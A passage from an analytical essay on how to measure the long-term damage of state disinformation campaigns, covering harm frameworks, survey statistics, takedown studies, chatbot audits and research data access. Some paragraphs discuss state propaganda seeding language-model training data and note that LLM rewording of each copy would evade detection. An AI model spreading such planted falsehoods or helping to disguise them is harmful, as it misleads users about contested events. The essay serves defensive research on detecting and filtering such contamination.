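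Text that a model learned in training is harder to remove, because the numbers that store a false claim also store everything else the model learned. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the effect of particular documents without damaging the model. Developers can train a model to answer certain questions differently, which may be enough for a well-known falsehood, but they have to know about the falsehood first. DFRLab says the only complete remedy is to retrain the model without the text.

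That makes filtering before training the better option, and at least one developer, the Latvian company Tilde, has tried it on propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model for 34 European languages. Tilde removed sites on public blacklists and sites banned under EU law, including the Pravda network. The remaining Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the company used software to sort it into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

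The filter would remove a Russian exile's account of the war from the training data along with a Kremlin columnist's, and the model would have less information about both. The published tests cover grammar, reading comprehension, general knowledge and translation, so they wouldn't show whether the filter made answers about Ukraine more accurate. The gap in the training data could also make the model more dependent on whatever it retrieves.

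Blacklisting sites would remove little of the Chinese state text, because about 2.7 million of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched, or 88%, were not on known government or news sites. Developers could catch many of these before training by using the same method as the researchers, which searches for the state's wording. The method works because Beijing repeats the same phrases, so it would work much less well if a sponsor had an LLM reword every copy.

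## How the damage could be measured

Nobody has an adequate way to measure this damage yet. Researchers led by Martin Innes of Cardiff University concluded this in a report on Russian operations against Britain for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Most assessments count views, likes and shares, measures that marketing firms developed to track advertising. According to *Foreign state disinformation campaigns too complex to be understood* (2026), Cardiff University's announcement of the report, a government relying on such figures may overestimate some campaigns, underestimate others and miss effects that build up over time.

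Fake accounts cause some of the overestimation. According to Beyond the Vote, Vera Tolz of the University of Manchester told a British parliamentary inquiry that bots accounted for 39% of engagement with RT, against 1.5% to 2% for the BBC. Researchers underestimate a story's reach when it spreads where they can't count it. View counts don't include the father's warning at the school gate in the port town, or a chatbot's answer based on a page that hardly anyone visits.

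### Effort, exposure and effect

The CREST report divides a campaign's influence into effort, exposure and effect. Effort is what the sponsor puts in, such as articles, accounts and staff. Exposure is how many people in the intended audience encounter the material. Effect is whatever changes in them as a result. Most published figures about state campaigns, including EEAS's count of incidents, describe effort.

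*Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026) divides the step from exposure to effect into six conditions. People act on a message only if they pay attention to it, find it credible, find it compatible with their own identity, believe that people who matter to them think the same, are able to act, and are willing to accept the consequences. If a million people encounter a message and half of those remaining drop out at each condition, about 15,600 act. If only a fifth drop out each time, about 262,000 do. Nobody knows the real rates, so a million views are compatible with either figure.

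Langlois-Berthelot and Janin conclude that influence is a change in behaviour compared with what people would have done without the campaign. They are right to make that comparison, but behaviour alone is too narrow a test for damage to shared knowledge. The woman in the port town who believes in the solvent still takes her children to the health service, so by this test, the campaign did not influence her.

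The CREST report distinguishes acute effects from chronic ones. An acute effect, like a run on bottled water in the week of the outbreak, is short-lived and follows a particular event. A chronic effect builds up as a sponsor repeatedly targets the same audience. The report says chronic effects are especially hard to measure and that Western analysts tend to judge campaigns over too short a period. A survey of Britain would also miss some effects because they occur in allied countries, where the sponsor wants to damage Britain's reputation.

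Innes and his colleagues doubt that any single scale can cover such varied operations. They propose comparing campaigns on five dimensions that make up a "harm footprint". Reproduction rate, a term from the study of epidemics, is how many more people each person passes the story to. Reach is the size of the audience, and resonance is how well the story fits what that audience already feels. Reactance, a term from psychology, is pushing back against pressure, as when Ukrainians who disliked Russia turned further against it after watching Russian television. The fifth dimension, "real world", covers offline consequences.

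The solvent story would have a small reach but strong resonance and real consequences. A video that got a million views and was forgotten within days would have the opposite footprint. Comparing footprints helps officials decide which campaign to deal with first, but not how much damage each one did. None of the five dimensions measures how long an effect lasts, which is odd in a report so concerned with chronic effects. Officials could get round this by measuring the same campaign's footprint again after one year and after five.

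### Grading a campaign as it happens

Investigators who have just found an operation can't wait five years. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), gave them a way to grade it immediately, using evidence that anyone can check:

| Category | How far the operation has got |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
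| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

The solvent story reached Category Four when the local newspaper covered the "water controversy", and it would reach Category Six if the neighbour cancelled the treaty. The scale depends little on view counts, so bots can't easily raise an operation's category. Category Six is its weak point, because a call for violence qualifies even if nobody reads it, and a harmless operation might qualify if it alarms a government into passing a law.

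The scale also works best for operations that try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) cites a case Anthropic reported in April 2025, in which a firm had used its Claude models to run fake personas that promoted political views for clients. Anthropic said that investigators also needed ways to assess operations that build relationships and join communities. An AI-run account that has chatted about football with the same two hundred people for three years would stay in Category One, however much they had come to trust it. The paper proposes a framework that also covers people's individual conversations with AI and information that models already contain.

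EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares Nimmo's Breakout Scale with five other frameworks. Only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index give clear instructions for scoring. Most of the six don't clearly separate potential impact, which analysts infer from how widely a story spread, from effective impact, which is what people then did or believed. All six involve some speculation. They are weakest at measuring trust and belief, where lasting damage would appear, because none has a developed method for psychological and social effects.

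### What researchers have already tested

Academic studies measure effects more directly. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) summarised a review of 82 studies published between 1995 and 2020. Each study compared people exposed to an operation with people who were not, and met minimum statistical standards. The clearest effects came from four to thirty years of exposure through newspapers, radio and television, or from a few days on social media. No study looked at effects over weeks or months, and the short studies often had no follow-up.

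Without such measurements, researchers can't estimate a decay rate. The coverage is also uneven. Of the studies, 74% covered traditional mass media and 27% involved people in the United States. Only one examined a foreign government's use of social media to sway voters in a democracy, and it found no effect on American Twitter users. Tolz's evidence suggests researchers have been studying the wrong places, since she found Russian operations much more influential in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America than in Britain or the United States.

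*Mass media, propaganda, and social influence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, re-analysed the same 82 studies. It also found that influence operations can work, but that the effects were small and that journals may have favoured studies that found an effect. If so, the true average effect is smaller still. Researchers can reduce this problem by registering each study before they collect data, so that others can see which results were never published.

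### Measuring false belief

The simplest way to measure how well a false belief survives is to ask the same question in the same words every few years. Pollsters have rarely done this with state falsehoods. The surveys on AIDS each worded the accusation differently, and nobody has a figure from before the campaign.

Pollsters who repeat a question over the years also need to allow for people who agree with almost any accusation against the authorities. They can do this by adding invented claims that no one has ever spread. Suppose 14% of the port town agree that solvent got into the water, and 9% agree that the health service hid a report on contaminated bread, which the pollsters made up. The campaign then accounts for about 5 points of the belief in the solvent. If the figures ten years later are 11% and 9%, it accounts for 2 points. The campaign's effect has fallen by three-fifths, although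 belief in the solvent has fallen by only about a fifth.

Subtracting belief in an invented claim from belief in a real disinformation claim is meaningless unless the two are equally plausible and target the same institution. Asking about a false claim also exposes people to it, and repetition makes claims seem truer. Pollsters should therefore put each claim to only a small part of the sample, use different people in the next poll, and tell everyone at the end which claims were false.

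Researchers could also ask about stories before a campaign uses them. Sponsors reuse a few, such as the claim that a foreign laboratory caused an outbreak, so asking about that one today would provide a baseline for the next epidemic. They should ask an open question, such as "What made people ill?", before listing any theories, because people are more likely to agree with a theory they are shown than to volunteer it.

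Asking people how much disinformation they have seen is much less useful. Aspen Institute Germany's *Hybrid Realities* (2025) reports a Eurobarometer survey in which about 68% of EU citizens said they had encountered disinformation or fake news in the past week. In some countries, including Hungary, Bulgaria and Estonia, more than 80% did. Respondents will count accurate articles they think are false and leave out forgeries that fooled them. The figure may be a fair measure of how widespread people think disinformation is, and that belief itself affects trust.

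### Measuring trust

Polls of stated trust can't separate real damage from deserved criticism. Two additions would make them easier to interpret.

One measure of the damage is behaviour, such as whether parents vaccinate their babies, whether patients collect prescriptions, or whether people leave when officials tell them to evacuate. If people say they trust the health service less but use it as before, they may only be grumbling. Researchers need to rule out other causes, because vaccination also falls when a clinic closes. The Pakistan study addressed this by confirming that vaccinators had kept coming.

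A second measure is whether people still believe reliable sources more than unreliable ones. Suppose pollsters show residents notices from the real health service and from a website that imitates it. At first residents believe 80% of the real notices and 30% of the imitations, a gap of 50 points. After a disinformation campaign they believe 65% and 15%. The gap is still 50 points, so a researcher who tracked only the gap would report no damage.

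But most notices that people meet are real. If 95 in every 100 are, residents at first judged 79.5 of the 100 correctly (95 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.7), and now they judge 66 correctly (95 × 0.65 + 5 × 0.85). General suspicion has reduced their correct judgements by 13.5 in every 100. Researchers should therefore publish belief in reliable sources and belief in unreliable ones separately, and estimate how often people meet each.

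### Auditing the record

The record is the easiest of the three to measure, because researchers can search it without surveying people. Li and colleagues have released their collection of 118 million state media articles, so others can repeat the count each year as developers collect new pages.

Their results also show why the counts matter as well as the percentages, which can't distinguish growth in government-controlled pages from a loss of independent ones. The share of English state media pages from government-controlled outlets jumped in 2016 because those outlets' pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. It rose in 2024 because independent publishers withdrew their pages. The first rise calls for better filtering, and the second calls for an agreement with publishers. The total also depends on how researchers count. It falls from 118 million articles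 to 58 million if they count each article once instead of every time it appears in a new collection.

For reference works, researchers could count how many Wikipedia articles cite outlets on a fixed list on the same date each year, and use the edit history to find how long each citation lasted. A state-made claim that editors remove within a day does much less damage than one that stays for six years.

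Chatbots also need repeated audits, but nearly all so far have been done only once. Shapiro complains that the existing work is either private research for product development or one-off studies by specialists, and he calls for large public audits in many languages. He interprets the evidence to mean that models don't consistently repeat Russian propaganda, and repeated audits would show whether that remains true as models change.

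A standing audit would need many more questions than most audits have. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of bad answers takes about 430 separate questions in each round, but the audit that produced the 5% figure used 13 prompts. A standing audit should also ask each question in at least two languages and have people compare the answers without knowing which is which, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese and English. The auditors must also save every answer, because they can't query a model after the company retires it.

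### How many people a survey needs

Surveys of belief and trust run into a harder problem, which is that small changes take enormous samples to detect. Suppose half of a population trusts the health service, and researchers compare two groups of n people each. By chance alone, the difference between the groups will typically be around √(0.5/n), which statisticians call its standard error. Researchers usually count a difference as real if it is at least 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of passing that test (80% power), the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. So for a true difference D, written as a proportion:

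n = 0.5 × (2.8 / D)²

| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 9 points | 480 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 3 points | 4,360 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0.3 points | 436,000 |

Detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes a sample twenty-five times as large. A typical survey has one or two thousand respondents, so it can detect a five-point drop in trust in an institution after a scandal, but not a one-point drop caused by a campaign. If a campaign lowered trust by 0.3 points a year, detecting one year's drop would take 436,000 people per group. After thirty years the drop would be nine points, and 480 people per group would be enough, if a suitable comparison group existed.

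Combining many years of surveys makes a gradual loss of trust easier to detect. Suppose trust falls by 0.3 points a year more in targeted regions than in others, and pollsters question 1,500 people in each group. With one survey at the start and one at the end, they would need about 24 years for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Surveying every year and fitting a line to the results would cut that to about 15 years, or about nine with 6,000 people in each group. The European Social Survey has asked about trust in parliaments and courts since 2002, so researchers already have some data to start from.

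A panel, which questions the same people each time, needs far fewer respondents than separate samples because most people give the same answer twice. Suppose only one in ten changes their answer between two surveys, in either direction. A panel of about 7,800 can then detect a one-point fall in trust, while separate samples would need 39,200 people in each survey. But people drop out of panels, and those who distrust institutions may well be the first to stop answering a university's questions. A panel that loses them would show trust holding steady when it was falling.

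Surveying more people in each region can't separate a campaign's effect on trust from the effects of local events, such as a hospital closing or a mayor going to prison. Suppose such events typically shift a region's trust by 3 points during the study. A comparison of one targeted region with one untargeted region will then typically be off by about 4 points, even if researchers question every resident. With 20 regions on each side, the typical error falls to just under 1 point, and researchers can detect an effect of about 2.7 points. With 100 on each side, they can detect an effect of 1.2 points. Researchers studying a slow campaign should therefore spend money on adding regions before surveying more people in each one.

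Low exposure makes damage harder to detect. If a campaign lowers trust in the health service by one point among the 2% of adults who saw it, the national figure falls by 0.02 points. By the formula, detecting that would take 98 million people in each sample, in a country that may have only 50 million adults. National surveys will never find such an effect, so researchers have to find out who saw the material.

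### Studies that could settle the dispute

A long-running panel that logs exposure would measure the damage most directly. Volunteers would let software on their phones or computers record which posts and pages appeared, and would answer questions about belief and trust every six months for ten years. Olejnik and colleagues log exposure this way, but for simulated users. Shapiro suggests that volunteers could donate the data that European privacy law entitles them to obtain from platforms.

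The panel should recruit people who see a lot of the material, because a random sample would contain too few of them, as in the study of Twitter users in 2016. The people who see the most also differ from other people to begin with, and a log can't remove that difference. But the log lets researchers check whether a person's trust fell before the exposure began, which would suggest that distrust led them to the material.

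Takedowns could supply the missing comparison. When a platform removes a network of fake accounts, exposure to it stops on a known date, and researchers can follow the people who had seen it. If the cumulative view is right, some of the damage should remain a year later, with more of it among people who were exposed for longer. If the sceptical view is right, these people should soon look like everyone else. If platforms or countries act at different times, people whose exposure hasn't yet stopped can serve as the comparison group.

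The weakness of this design is that platforms and governments choose when to act for a reason, often an election or a war. The EU banned RT and Sputnik just after Russia invaded Ukraine, when opinions about Russia were changing anyway. A platform that found forty small networks could avoid this problem by removing them in random order over six weeks. Some false accounts would stay up a few weeks longer than necessary. That is hard to defend if they are telling people not to vaccinate, so the platform should remove those at once and randomise the rest.

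Platforms still have the means to do this. *Tech Dependencies Undermine UK National Security*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that platforms have largely kept their policies against coordinated foreign interference, although X dropped many of its other misinformation rules and Meta replaced its fact-checkers. It adds that investigators' working environment has clearly changed. The results would also help governments choose a response because, as Colley notes, researchers still lack clear evidence on which responses work.

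State disinformation often contains distinctive details that researchers could use to track a story. The name Fort Detrick served as a rough marker of the KGB's AIDS campaign, but an invented detail, such as the nonexistent Danish instructor Jepp Hansen, works better because nobody could have picked it up elsewhere. Researchers could record such names when they first expose a story, then search for them every year in web archives, chatbot answers and people's replies to open questions. An LLM that rewords an article will usually keep the names in it. Fact-checkers repeat the names too, so researchers would have to separate the pages that spread the story from those that debunk it. A sponsor could also defeat the method by using a different name in each copy.

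A register of falsehoods would show how often state lies last, which famous cases can't. Researchers could draw a hundred stories at random from the incidents that EEAS recorded in 2025, then test belief in them in 2030 and 2035, along with belief in invented claims for comparison. The register could also test the Breakout Scale. If stories that reached Category Four or higher last no longer than those in Category One, investigators should stop treating the category as a guide to lasting harm. This seems to me the cheapest study on the list and the one most worth starting now.

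Whatever the study's design, researchers who believe the damage accumulates and those who doubt it should write down their forecasts before anyone sees the data. Suppose the first group predicts that a campaign's audience will still have lost 3 points of trust a year after a takedown, the sceptics predict no loss, and the study finds a loss of 2 points. If the standard error is 1 point, that result is about 4.5 times as likely under the first forecast as under the second, which is some evidence for lasting damage. If the standard error is 2.5 points, the ratio is about 1.3, and neither side would have much reason to change its view. Agreeing on the forecasts first makes the two sides work out how large the study has to be and say which result would change their minds.

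### Who holds the data

Most of these studies need information that private companies hold. Bateman and colleagues write that researchers struggle to get important data from platforms and governments, and lack funding and common terms. Platforms have little reason to publish evidence that their services damaged anyone. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to open some data to vetted researchers, which gives European studies an advantage.

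An exposure log covering everything a volunteer has read over ten years can reveal their illnesses, religion and politics, and a hostile service that stole it could use it to choose targets. Software could keep the full log on the volunteer's device, compare it with a list of known state-made material, and send researchers only the number of matches. The log would have to stay on the device for years, because investigators often uncover an operation long after people have seen its material.

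Governments also collect evidence, but the United States has closed several of the offices that did so. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, shut in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse, and the department closed the smaller office that replaced it in April 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025. Monitoring has not stopped, since American officials were still describing Operation Overload's videos in September 2026. But the closures interrupt the long series of comparable reports needed to study slow effects. In Britain the work is spread thinly across at least six departments and agencies, and according to CREST there is no single view of how large the threat is.

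Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would agree on standards of evidence and share their findings without depending on any one government. Platforms would supply narrowly defined data in a form that protects users' privacy, and vetted researchers would analyse it in a secure setting. Journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers would add their own evidence. An impartial international body could investigate serious cross-border incidents and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify penalties.

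An observatory of this kind would mostly improve the evidence on effort and exposure. Even a hundred verified reports of incidents wouldn't show whether anyone in the port town had stopped trusting the health service. Schroeder and colleagues separately call for funding to measure the effects on society, and that money would have to pay for the surveys.

Any funder would have to keep paying for a long time. Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation*, expect progress to take decades and need major research infrastructure. The baseline surveys and the saved chatbot answers should come first, because researchers can't go back to ask people what they believed in 2026 or question a chatbot that its developer has withdrawn. The analysis of old web archives and platform data can wait, since researchers can do it whenever they get access.
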